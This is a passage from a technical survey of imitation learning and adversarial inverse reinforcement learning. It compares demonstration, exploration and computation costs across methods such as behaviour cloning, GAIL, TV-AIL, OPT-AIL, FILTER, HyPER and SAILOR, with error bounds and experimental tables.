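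*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method with a deliberately small reward class. PARED describes each response by a small set of features, and a lightweight discriminator trained only on these features supplies an explicit reward. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal used this reward to rerank finished responses and to train the policy by adversarial reinforcement learning. They report improvements both for a base model and for one that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The second result is more relevant to the equivalence, which predicts no benefit from a reward class that matches the policy class. That result is consistent with the idea that a narrow reward class helps, but the choice of features may also supply information that the demonstrations do not contain, as the signs did in Syed and Schapire's method.

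## How many demonstrations each formulation needs

A narrow reward class can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but only if the learner can work out how to behave under each reward, which depends on its access to the environment and the expert. Swamy and colleagues sort both direct and adversarial methods into three games by this access.

### Three games and their error bounds

In each game, the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses a function that separates the learner from the expert. That function is a reward, a Q-function for the learner's policy, or a Q-function for the expert's policy. These three choices correspond to the three ways of writing the imitation gap.

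| What the learner matches | Access needed | Upper bound on the gap | Lower bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on its own rollouts | Environment | $\varepsilon H$ | $\varepsilon H$ | GAIL, maximum entropy methods |
| Its own Q-values on expert data | Demonstrations only | $\varepsilon H^2$ | $\varepsilon H^2$ | Behaviour cloning, ValueDICE, AdVIL |
| The expert's Q-values on its own rollouts | Environment and queries | $\varepsilon\kappa H$ | $\varepsilon H$ | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

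The bounds omit constants. The training error $\varepsilon$ is the largest average difference per step that the opponent can still find when training ends, with its functions rescaled to a common range. Summing over the episode gives every upper bound a factor of $H$. The second row has another factor of $H$ because the learner's Q-values can be $H$ times as large as a reward. In the third row, the extra factor is only $\kappa$.

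Swamy and colleagues prove the lower bounds with the cliff path. Suppose $H=100$, $\varepsilon=0.001$, and the walker can go wrong only at the first step. In the reward game, the opponent can penalize every step spent at the bottom, so an error of 0.001 allows a fall in only one episode in a thousand. The expected loss is $0.001\times100=0.1$, or $\varepsilon H$. A learner trained on expert data is compared with the expert only on the path, where they can differ at just one of the 100 steps. It can therefore fall in a tenth of episodes with an average error of $0.1/100=0.001$, and its expected loss is $0.1\times100=10$, or $\varepsilon H^2$.

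For the game with queries, Swamy and colleagues reuse the argument for rewards, since the expert could not climb back up either. This gives a lower bound of only $\varepsilon H$ on the loss, a factor of $\kappa$ below the upper bound.

The error $\varepsilon$ measures something different in each row, so the rows do not rank the methods. A policy that falls at the first step in a tenth of episodes, and so loses 10, has a training error of 0.1 in the reward game and 0.001 in the other two. With $\kappa=100$, the three upper bounds are $0.1\times100$, $0.001\times100^2$ and $0.001\times100\times100$, all equal to 10. Reward matching has the smallest multiplier, but its error already includes the consequences of each mistake, so reaching the same numerical error is harder.

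### What known dynamics save

Rajaraman and colleagues studied how many demonstrations are needed to reach a given training error in tabular problems with a deterministic expert and a separate policy for each step, where the best offline gap is of order $|\mathcal S|H^2/n$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also considers a learner that knows the transition law. Its method, Mimic-MD, copies the expert wherever the demonstrations include the expert's action. Elsewhere, it uses the transition law to choose actions that keep its occupancy measure close to the expert's, which also lets it recover from mistakes.

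*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that this method is computationally efficient and has a gap of at most order $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/n$. It also shows that no learner can improve on the power of $H$ in general, even with known dynamics. For 20 states, 100 steps and a target gap of 5, the formulas give 40,000 demonstrations when the dynamics are unknown and 4,000 when they are known, ignoring constants.

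Known dynamics can help even more if the expert is also optimal for the true reward. For problems with three states and a reward only at the last step, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose gap is of order $1/n$, whatever the horizon. Without the dynamics, knowing that the expert is optimal does not improve the rate, because the learner cannot tell which behaviour is optimal for a candidate reward.

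A learner that doesn't know the transition law can interact with the environment instead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* that the tabular algorithm MB-TAIL also needs order $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, plus $H^3|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of interaction. In the example, with two actions, MB-TAIL saves 36,000 demonstrations but needs 32 million episodes.

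### Why one demonstration can be enough

None of these worst-case rates explains how adversarial methods can learn from a single demonstration. Xu, Li and colleagues tested this on the simulated hopper in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022). Their method, TV-AIL, minimizes the total absolute difference between the learner's and the demonstrations' occupancy measures at each step. The table shows the imitation gap after training on one demonstration.

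| Episode length | Behaviour cloning | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

The behaviour cloning baseline may have been weak, since in *Rethinking ValueDice* behaviour cloning with weight decay nearly matched the expert from one complete trajectory. But Xu and colleagues also give a tabular explanation that does not depend on network training.

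Xu and colleagues study problems in which one wrong action is fatal, such as a fall for the hopper. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 and may lead to any good state. Every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state, from which the agent can never return to a good one. The cliff path is one such problem and is the standard worst case for behaviour cloning. However, they prove that TV-AIL takes the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last, including in states that the demonstrations never visit. Its gap is therefore at most 1, whatever the horizon or the number of states.

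A two-step walk, adapted from their example, shows why. The walker starts on the left or right side of a path with equal probability. A correct step leads to either side with equal probability, and a wrong step leads over the edge. Both of the two demonstrations start on the left, and at the second step one is on the left and the other on the right. They contain no first step from the right, so behaviour cloning picks one of the two actions at random there. It falls in a quarter of episodes and loses both rewards each time, so its gap is $0.25\times2=0.5$.

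Suppose TV-AIL takes the wrong action on the right side with probability $q$ at the first step. The mismatch at that step is 1 for any $q$, because no demonstration starts on the right. At the second step, the demonstrations are divided equally between the two sides. The learner has fallen with probability $q/2$, so each side is short by $q/4$ and the bottom has an excess of $q/2$. The total mismatch is

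$$1+2\cdot\frac q4+\frac q2=1+q,$$

which is smallest at $q=0$, the expert's choice. The later states reveal which earlier action must have been right. No later state exists to correct the last action, so the learner can still lose 1 there.

The full bound on TV-AIL's gap in these problems is of order $\min\{1,\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n}\}$, while behaviour cloning's is of order $\min\{H,|\mathcal S|H^2/n\}$. In a test with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, TV-AIL's gap was 0.71 and behaviour cloning's was 998.87. With ten demonstrations, the gaps were still 0.55 and 997.60.

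The proof assumes that the learner knows the transition law and finds an exact minimum. It also depends on the links between good states. If every state leads only to itself, later steps give no extra information about earlier actions. Xu and colleagues show that TV-AIL's gap can then be of order $\min\{H,H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n}\}$, and that no better bound holds for all such problems. Once $n$ exceeds $|\mathcal S|H^2$, behaviour cloning has the better worst-case guarantee. Adversarial methods should therefore have their largest advantage when mistakes are irreversible, the expert's states are well connected and demonstrations are scarce.

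### Function classes in place of tables

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless for camera images. OPT-AIL, from Xu and colleagues' 2024 paper, depends instead on the size of a reward class. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and store the trajectory.
2. Update the reward with a no-regret algorithm.
3. Fit a Q-function that is consistent with this reward on the stored transitions, with a bonus for a high value in the starting state.
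4. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The bonus raises the learner's value estimates for actions it has not tried, which encourages exploration. After the last round, the algorithm returns one of the policies at random.

Its imitation gap is the sum of two errors. The policy error is how far the learner falls short of the expert under the rewards chosen during training. The reward error is how much more the true reward separates the two than those chosen rewards do. More interaction can reduce the policy error, but the reward error also depends on the demonstrations, because the learner must estimate the expert's return under every candidate reward. Suppose that $R$ is finite and returns lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, all the estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

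$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2|R|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

OPT-AIL's bound on demonstrations has the same form. If $R$ is infinite, $|R|$ is replaced by the covering number of $R$, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in it. The size of the policy class does not appear in the bound.

$R$ must contain the true reward, and the Q-function class must contain the optimal Q-function for every reward in $R$. The class must also be closed under Bellman updates, meaning that for any $Q$ in the class, it also contains the function that adds a candidate reward to the best next value under $Q$. As with SPOIL's assumption, using a larger class does not guarantee closure. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also cites a 2026 journal paper, *Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*.

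MB-AIL, a model-based method that Li and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in their paper on second-order guarantees, learns the transition law instead of a Q-function. It keeps every candidate model that explains the collected transitions almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy and model that together predict the highest return under the current reward. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the number of demonstrations it needs is of order

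$$\frac{v_E\log|R|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\log|R|}{\varepsilon},$$

where $v_E$ is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in $R$. A bound that depends on this variance is called second-order. It is tighter when the expert's episodes are all alike.

If the expert, the environment and the starting state are all deterministic, the variance is zero and the bound falls to $\log|R|/\varepsilon$. Even this bound is loose, because every demonstration is the same and the first one gives the expert's exact return under every reward. Results on nearly deterministic robots therefore provide little evidence about these rates.

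Li and colleagues tested MB-AIL on three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each. The last two columns show roughly how many environment steps each method needed to reach its best performance.

| Robot | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | OPT-AIL steps | MB-AIL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
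| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

MB-AIL's main advantage over OPT-AIL on the first two robots was needing fewer steps. The humanoid result is striking, but it is an average of only three runs.

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the networks on one task. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, while reducing the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer cut the return to 705. They take this as evidence that rewards are simpler than policies. However, the smaller policy network may have failed because it was harder to optimize, and the experiment did not measure how many demonstrations either network needs.

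### Policy class or reward class

Maximum likelihood has to rule out wrong policies, while the game has to estimate returns under many rewards. For a deterministic expert in a random environment, with returns of at most 1, the two approaches need on the order of

$$n_{\text{likelihood}}\approx\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{\text{game}}\approx\frac{\log|R|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

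demonstrations. The first is Foster and colleagues' rate for behaviour cloning. The powers of $\varepsilon$ differ because a single disagreement with a deterministic expert is enough to reject a policy, whereas the game compares averages, whose errors shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. Those averages also contain luck from the environment, which does not affect likelihood over policies.

Suppose $\log|\Pi|=10{,}000$ and $\log|R|=20$. Ignoring constants and taking $v_E$ to be 1, the formulas give:

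| Target gap $\varepsilon$ | Likelihood over policies | Game over rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.002 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

The two formulations need the same number of demonstrations at $\varepsilon=\log|R|/\log|\Pi|=0.002$. The game needs fewer when the gap is larger than this, and likelihood needs fewer when it is smaller. An engineer who can tolerate losing five per cent of the largest possible return would prefer the game, at least by this measure.

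This crossover exists only for a deterministic expert in a random environment. If the expert's actions are random too, the number of demonstrations likelihood needs in the worst case is also proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, likelihood then needs 4 million demonstrations and the game needs 8,000, and this ratio of 500 is the same for every $\varepsilon$.

### When the comparison is fair

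The comparison requires $\Pi$ to contain the expert's policy and $R$ to contain the true reward, so we can't make $R$ small by leaving out something the expert cares about.

Counting only demonstrations also favours the game, because it leaves out the effort the game needs to learn how the environment works. If $R$ contains only the true reward, the game needs no demonstrations and becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Viano and colleagues prove that learning can still take many episodes when the reward class is small. In their two-step problems, the learner knows the reward exactly but does not know which first action leads to a rewarded state. Because the right action can differ from state to state, any learner needs order $|\mathcal S|/\varepsilon$ episodes, even if it can query the expert during each one.

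The expert's Q-function does contain this information, because it shows which first action is better. Viano and colleagues' algorithm OVI uses it in the game with queries. OVI fixes the policy for one step before learning the next, so that the states in which it queries the expert do not shift during learning. If returns are at most 1 and a finite class $\mathcal Q$ contains the expert's Q-function, OVI needs on the order of $H^5\log|\mathcal A|\log|\mathcal Q|/\varepsilon^4$ queries. A variant, OVI+, reduces this to $H^3\log|\mathcal Q|/\varepsilon^2$, although the number of episodes still grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. With $\log|\mathcal Q|=20$, $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, even the OVI+ formula gives 8 billion queries, so the result is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter.

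Offline learners cannot use a small Q-function class in the same way. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with two candidate Q-functions in which every offline method needs order $|\mathcal S|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. The demonstrations show only one good action in each state they visit. A learner that reaches a state absent from the demonstrations may be unable to determine which Q-function applies, whereas OVI can do so with a single query.

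The comparison also uses upper bounds, which may overstate how many demonstrations are needed. Li and colleagues prove that in some problems any learner needs on the order of $v/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, even with interaction, where $v$ is the largest variance of the return under any policy and reward in the classes. This lower bound lacks the factor $\log|R|$ that multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$ in their upper bound. They describe proving a general lower bound with such a factor, either $\log|\Pi|$ or $\log|R|$, as an open problem even for tabular problems. A large neural network may therefore need far fewer demonstrations than a count of its possible policies suggests.

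A learner that maximises likelihood can also use a small reward class, as in the maze with 100 candidate goals. If the learner knows the dynamics, the expert is optimal for some reward in $R$, and each reward has a single, deterministic optimal policy, this method needs about $\log|R|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, or 400 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, compared with the game's 8,000. The game's advantage over behaviour cloning in the worked example therefore comes from its smaller class. The game needs more demonstrations than this method because its guarantee also covers experts that are not optimal.

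### Faster rates for a regularized gap

Recent work reduces the power of $\varepsilon$ by changing the objective. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize squared rewards on both expert and learner data, much as LS-IQ does. They also penalize the policy for departing from a reference policy, which could come from behaviour cloning. With their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, the required numbers of demonstrations and episodes both grow only as $1/\varepsilon$, even if the expert's actions vary. The penalties give both players' objectives curvature, so the effect of an estimation error grows with its square, as in the $1/n$ rates for the entropy-regularized game.

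Here, however, $\varepsilon$ is the regularized gap, and the penalty weights stay fixed. A policy with zero regularized gap may still earn less than the expert under the true reward. Zhou and colleagues point out that their result therefore does not contradict the $1/\varepsilon^2$ lower bounds for the plain imitation gap. For a small reward penalty with weight $\alpha$, their bound on the number of demonstrations is proportional to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$. If $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ so that the penalty's effect also vanishes, the bound returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

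The final table lists the main guarantees on a common scale, where the total reward of an episode is at most 1. The rates omit constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Method | Main assumptions | Demonstrations for a gap of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, tabular | Deterministic expert; separate policy for each step | $H\lvert\mathcal S\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| Mimic-MD | The same, with known dynamics | $\sqrt H\,\lvert\mathcal S\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
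| TV-AIL, worst case | Tabular; deterministic expert; known dynamics | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| TV-AIL, fatal mistakes | The same, with well-connected good states | One if $\varepsilon\ge 1/H$; otherwise $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert/(H^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Behaviour cloning | Deterministic expert in $\Pi$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| Behaviour cloning | Stochastic expert in $\Pi$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ at worst |
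| OPT-AIL | True reward in $R$; Q-class closed under Bellman updates; interaction | $\log\lvert R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| MB-AIL | True reward in $R$; dynamics in the model class; interaction | $v_E\log\lvert R\rvert/\varepsilon^2+\log\lvert R\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| OVI+ | Expert's Q-function in $\mathcal Q$; interaction and queries | $H^3\log\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ single-action queries |
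| Dually Regularized AIL | Fixed penalties; Q-class closed under regularized Bellman updates; interaction | Grows as $1/\varepsilon$, for the regularized gap only |

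## How much exploration and computation each formulation needs

The number of demonstrations a method needs doesn't measure how much the learner must explore. Consider a binary tree of depth 20 in which the expert always turns left and only the expert's leaf gives a reward. A learner that tries the $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ leaves one by one needs about 524,000 episodes on average, or 10.5 million steps, to find the reward. Behaviour cloning could copy the path from a single demonstration without interacting with the environment.

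### A search that ignores the demonstrations

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* proves that traditional inverse reinforcement learning can require this blind search. In the proof, each candidate reward function gives reward at only one leaf, and the learner must achieve more than half of the best possible return. Both the primal and dual versions then need at least order $|\mathcal A|^H$ environment steps, because they use the demonstrations to choose the reward but not to search for a policy.

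The learner may have to repeat the search in later rounds. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the reward player rewards the expert's leaf and one spurious leaf, and can move the spurious reward between rounds. The paper points out that the learner then competes against all policies, although competing against those that visit similar states to the expert would be enough.

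Updating the policy in small steps, as GAIL does, does not remove the exploration problem. Ren and colleagues tracked such a method over its first 100,000 environment steps and found that the reward player could repeatedly choose a new reward that separated the learner from the expert. They conclude that any adversarial method may have to solve a hard exploration problem at least once.

The problem's difficulty depends on the reward class. In the proof, only the leaves can have rewards. If the reward can depend on every state, as GAIL's discriminator can, the first left turn leads to a state that the expert visits more often than the learner does, so that turn can earn a reward immediately and the learner can find the path one turn at a time. The search remains hard when the reward depends only on the outcome, such as whether a robot got out of a maze.

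### Starting from the expert's states

The demonstrations contain the states that a good policy visits, and a learner that can start from those states has much less to explore. Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), from the same 2023 paper as the proof, trains a separate policy for each step and works backwards from the last one:

1. Reset the learner to a state that the expert visited at step $h$.
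2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the episode ends.
3. After enough such runs, choose the policy for step $h$ by solving a small min-max game. The opponent picks the reward under which the expert's actions lead to higher totals than the learner's.
4. Move back to step $h-1$.

In the binary tree, trying both actions once in each of the expert's 20 states takes 40 short runs, or 420 steps in total.

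For general problems, the number of environment steps needed to train the policy for one step $h$ is at most of order

$$\log\!\Bigl(\frac{|\Pi||R|}{\delta}\Bigr)\,\frac{H^3|\mathcal A|^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed training error and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. Training all $H$ policies multiplies this by $H$. The total is polynomial in the horizon, but the bound is loose. With a million policies, a million rewards and a target gap of 0.5, the formula gives over 10 trillion steps for the 20-level tree, far more than blind search. Ignoring constants, it falls below the cost of blind search only when the tree has about 50 levels.

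Training a separate policy for each step is impractical when an episode has 1,000 steps, so a second algorithm, No-Regret Moment Matching, trains a single policy. In each round, it resets the learner to an expert state from a random step, takes one random action, and follows the current policy to the end of the episode. It then refits the policy to the results of all rounds so far.

These methods find policies that compete with the expert, but they may not find the best response to the current reward. The no-regret proof still holds because it only requires policies that match the expert on average.

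### The return of quadratic error

Resets reduce the exploration needed, but the imitation gap can again grow with $H^2$. On the cliff path, if resets are spread evenly over the 100 steps, only 1% of training runs start at the first step. A walker that falls there in 10% of episodes therefore has a training error $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 per step, but it loses an average of 10 units of return, which equals $\varepsilon H^2$.

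Behaviour cloning has the same worst case, but MMDP can do better because it takes later mistakes into account. In the 2023 paper's example, the expert stays in the middle of three rows, and the learner earns a reward for every step in the top two. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step moves down by mistake with probability 0.1, and its later policies go straight. Behaviour cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle row at the first step, so over 100 steps it loses $0.1\times99=9.9$ on average. MMDP tries out the faulty later policies before choosing the first action, so it moves up first, and the mistake then only takes it back to the middle row.

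The paper's practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes the two kinds of start. With probability $\alpha$ a run starts from an expert state, and otherwise from a state that the learner reached itself. If $\varepsilon_1$ is the training error from the expert's states and $\varepsilon_2$ is the error over full episodes, at least one of the trained policies has a gap no larger than

$$\min\{\varepsilon_1H^2,\ \varepsilon_2H\}.$$

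However, doing well on the mixture does not ensure that either error is small, and the paper gives no useful bound on them.

Resets also complicate the reward update. A run that starts halfway through an episode covers only the second half of that episode, so the learner needs separate full episodes to compare itself with the expert. Estimating the gap between learner and expert from partial runs would be much noisier. If the rewards at different steps are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate over 100 steps has variance $9{,}900\sigma^2$ from partial runs and $200\sigma^2$ from full ones. The published learning curves count only the steps used to improve the policy, not these extra episodes, although the baseline used them too.

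FILTER learned faster than a strong adversarial baseline on four of five simulated tasks. On walking robots, $\alpha=0.5$ worked better than $\alpha=1$, perhaps because the learner also had to practise accelerating. When a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze, $\alpha=1$ worked best. Ren and colleagues later disclosed that the strongest maze results had also relied on training with the expert's transitions. In their tests without those transitions, FILTER scored zero in the maze.

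### Training on the expert's transitions

Most physical robots cannot be placed in arbitrary states. Ren and colleagues avoid the need for this with hybrid training, in which the learner fits its Q-function or model to a mixture of its own data and the expert's. The expert's transitions include high-value states, so the learner does not have to discover them by chance.

Their first algorithm, HyPE, takes a small reward step and then runs an ordinary off-policy algorithm on both sources of data. After $M$ policy iterations in each of $T$ rounds, the gap is at most of order

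$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt M}+\frac{H\,\text{Reg}_T}{T},$$

where $\text{Reg}_T$ is the reward player's regret when losses are scaled to one step. Keeping the first term linear in $H$ takes about $H^2$ policy iterations per round. The guarantee requires the expert's policy to be in the policy class, and the Q-function class must be closed under Bellman updates, the assumption that OPT-AIL also makes. The transitions must also have a restricted structure, known as low bilinear rank. Without such assumptions, hybrid training may still help, but the theory does not promise it.

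The second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the transitions from the same mixture. It then resets the learner to expert states inside the model, where resets require only computation. It uses the real environment only to run the current policy and collect data. In exchange, the bound multiplies errors in the model by a factor of $H^2$.

Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on four simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each. They occasionally replaced the learner's action with a random one, because behaviour cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. HyPE and HyPER reached the highest returns, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks. HyPER ran for only 150,000 environment steps, while the model-free methods ran for a million. With five demonstrations, HyPE still learned fastest among the model-free adversarial methods, but HyPER did poorly, probably because it could not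 learn an accurate model from so little data.

On the harder maze task, HyPE made some progress but matched behaviour cloning only after Ren and colleagues added resets in the environment. HyPER beat behaviour cloning without resets in the environment, and matched it with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. Inside the model, HyPER started from expert states near the end of the demonstrations and gradually moved towards the beginning, much as MMDP does. This result depended on a large dataset, since Ren and colleagues pretrained the model on the maze demonstrations and found that small samples left parts of the maze almost uncovered.

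Simpler versions of hybrid training also help. In tests on four simulated robots, *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* added expert transitions to the learner's replay buffer. The learner reached 90 per cent of the expert's return after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps, significantly sooner than without the expert transitions. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds a second change. To estimate the value of an expert state, it uses the expert's recorded next action instead of one from the learner's policy, which may still be poor. Both changes work with any adversarial method that uses an off-policy algorithm.

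### What resets cannot guarantee

The polynomial bounds for resets assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a result by Jia and colleagues to show that, without this assumption, the number of samples or expert queries needed can be exponential in the number of steps, $H$. For any number $C$ up to $2^H$, there are problems with two actions and $C$ candidate policies in which every learner needs order $C$ expert queries or order $C$ samples from a generative model to come within 1/4 of the best return. With 20 steps, $C$ can be about a million. The result holds even if the learner knows the true reward and the expert answers each query with an exact Q-value.

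An efficient method therefore needs some other assumption. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose reward-agnostic policy completeness, which measures how well the policy class can improve on any of its own policies in the states the expert visits. Its error is

$$\varepsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,f\in R}\Bigl\{\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_E}\bigl[\max_a A_f^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_f^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

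where $A_f^\pi$ is the advantage under the reward $f$. The first term is the improvement from choosing the best action separately in every state, and the second is the most that a single policy in the class can achieve.

Suppose a car's camera cannot distinguish two equally common junctions, and the car should turn left at one and right at the other. At each junction, the advantage over the current policy is 0.1 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. A policy that could choose separately at each junction would gain 0.1 on average. But every policy in the class must turn left equally often at both, so it gains nothing on average, and $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is at least 0.1.

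Their algorithm, GUITAR, combines a no-regret reward update with backwards policy training from reset states, as in MMDP. With unlimited demonstrations and resets to the expert's states, its gap after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\ \le\ H\varepsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\log|R|}{T}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the policy solver. More interaction can reduce the last two terms, but the first is fixed by the policy class, the reward class and the environment.

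Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call a class approximately complete if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays below a constant as $H$ grows, and conclude that errors then do not compound. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because rewards of at most 1 per step already limit the gap to $H$, so a constant of 1 guarantees nothing. For $H=100$, keeping the first two terms at 5 each requires $\varepsilon_\Pi=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.0005$. The condition also does not account for whether a policy can recover from a mistake, a limitation they acknowledge with the example of a cliff.

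*Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, an earlier draft by the same four researchers, has the same algorithm and main theorem. The draft recommends adding resets to states from suboptimal data when demonstrations are scarce, and measures how well those states cover the expert's. The later version instead measures how well they cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can represent.

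The experiments in the later version test this choice of reset states. In one maze, a barrier kept the learner, a simulated four-legged robot, from following the expert's route. GUITAR reset the learner to states from a policy that could get around the barrier, and was the only interactive method that solved the maze. FILTER spent its training on expert states that the learner could not reach. In another test, the learner's limbs were a different length from the expert's, so FILTER could not be used, and GUITAR learned faster than a method without resets. But GUITAR's reset states in these tests came from an optimal policy for the learner's body. An engineer who had such a policy would not need imitation learning, so the tests show the value of good reset states more than how to get them.

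### Searching while the robot acts

The methods so far search during training and then deploy a fixed policy. SAILOR (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025, *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*) continues to search after deployment. It starts with a diffusion policy trained by behaviour cloning, then learns three more components from the demonstrations and the robot's own runs. A world model predicts the results of the robot's actions, a reward model scores how much the predicted states resemble the expert's, and a critic estimates the rewards beyond the planning horizon. The reward model is a discriminator that SAILOR retrains as its behaviour changes, so the method is adversarial.

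To choose an action, SAILOR goes through four steps:

1. The cloned policy proposes a plan of eight actions.
2. The planner samples 256 small corrections to that plan and simulates each corrected plan in the world model.
3. It scores the results with the reward model and the critic, samples new corrections around the best ones, and repeats this for six iterations in total.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, then plans again from what it observes.

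SAILOR's planner simulates 12,288 steps for each real one. To reuse some of that work, SAILOR periodically trains the cloned policy on actions the planner chose.

Jain, Mohta and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, and it had a higher success rate than the diffusion policy on every task, at every number of demonstrations tested. On three tasks, they collected up to 200 demonstrations for behaviour cloning, roughly five to ten times as many as SAILOR had. The success rate of behaviour cloning levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and stayed below SAILOR's. A model-free adversarial method that updated the diffusion policy directly also did worse than SAILOR, even with five times as much interaction. That method used a different image encoder for its reward model, so the world model may not explain the whole difference.

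A planner that searches more might exploit errors in the learned reward. Jain, Mohta and colleagues tested this by sampling eight times as many corrections as in training, and success did not fall. Training took 36 hours on one graphics processor for 500,000 environment steps, or about four steps a second. They give no training times for the baselines.

### Comparing total costs

Exploration and computation differ most between methods that solve a new reinforcement learning problem for every reward and methods that change the reward during a single run. If one run takes a million steps, the 30 rounds of Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment would take 30 million in an unknown environment. A single run with a changing reward can also be long, because the policy has to keep adapting to it. GAIL, for example, has needed up to 25 million steps on simulated robots.

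| Method | Work in each update | Total reinforcement learning | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | One supervised step | None | None |
| AdVIL, SPOIL, offline ValueDICE and IQ-Learn | Value and policy steps on recorded data | None in the environment | None |
| Projection, maximum entropy | A full run for each reward | One run per round | Every round, unless the dynamics are known |
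| GAIL, Successor Feature Matching | Reward or feature steps and a policy step | One run with a changing reward | At least once |
| FILTER, GUITAR | Policy improvement from reset states | One run (FILTER) or one solve per round (GUITAR) | Mostly near the reset states |
| HyPE | Reward and policy steps on mixed data | One run with a changing reward | Reduced by expert data |
| HyPER, SAILOR | Model, reward and policy or critic steps | Mostly inside a learned model | Some in the environment, more in the model |

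Direct methods can still require exploration. Successor Feature Matching and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning must reach the expert's states by acting in the environment. SQIL and online IQ-Learn must too, but half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, so they already use a form of hybrid training. DAgger also acts in the environment, but the expert supplies the correct actions, so the learner doesn't have to search for them.

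Learning a Q-function without a separate reward removes the inner loop, but the Q-function then has to capture the effect of the dynamics as well. Ren and colleagues note that demonstrations from cars with different tyre friction may have no consistent Q-function, even though a single reward could describe them all. In their tests with random disturbances, IQ-Learn performed worse than behaviour cloning on some robots and was unstable on others. They suspect that IQ-Learn did not model the randomness well implicitly.

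Offline methods avoid exploration altogether, whether they are direct or adversarial, but their errors can compound.

Few papers report training times on comparable setups, and those that do show no consistent advantage for direct methods. Swamy reports that AdVIL reached the same quality as ValueDICE with a tenth of the computation, although both are adversarial and used only recorded data. In Chen and colleagues' kitchen test, IQ-Learn took about seven times as long as their staged method, although both are direct. PIRO's iterations took far longer than GAIL's, but the two methods do different amounts of work per iteration. An engineer with a fast simulator may prefer a method that takes many simple steps, while on a physical robot even 36 hours of computation may be preferable to the additional interaction it replaces.

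## When the learner cannot represent the expert's policy

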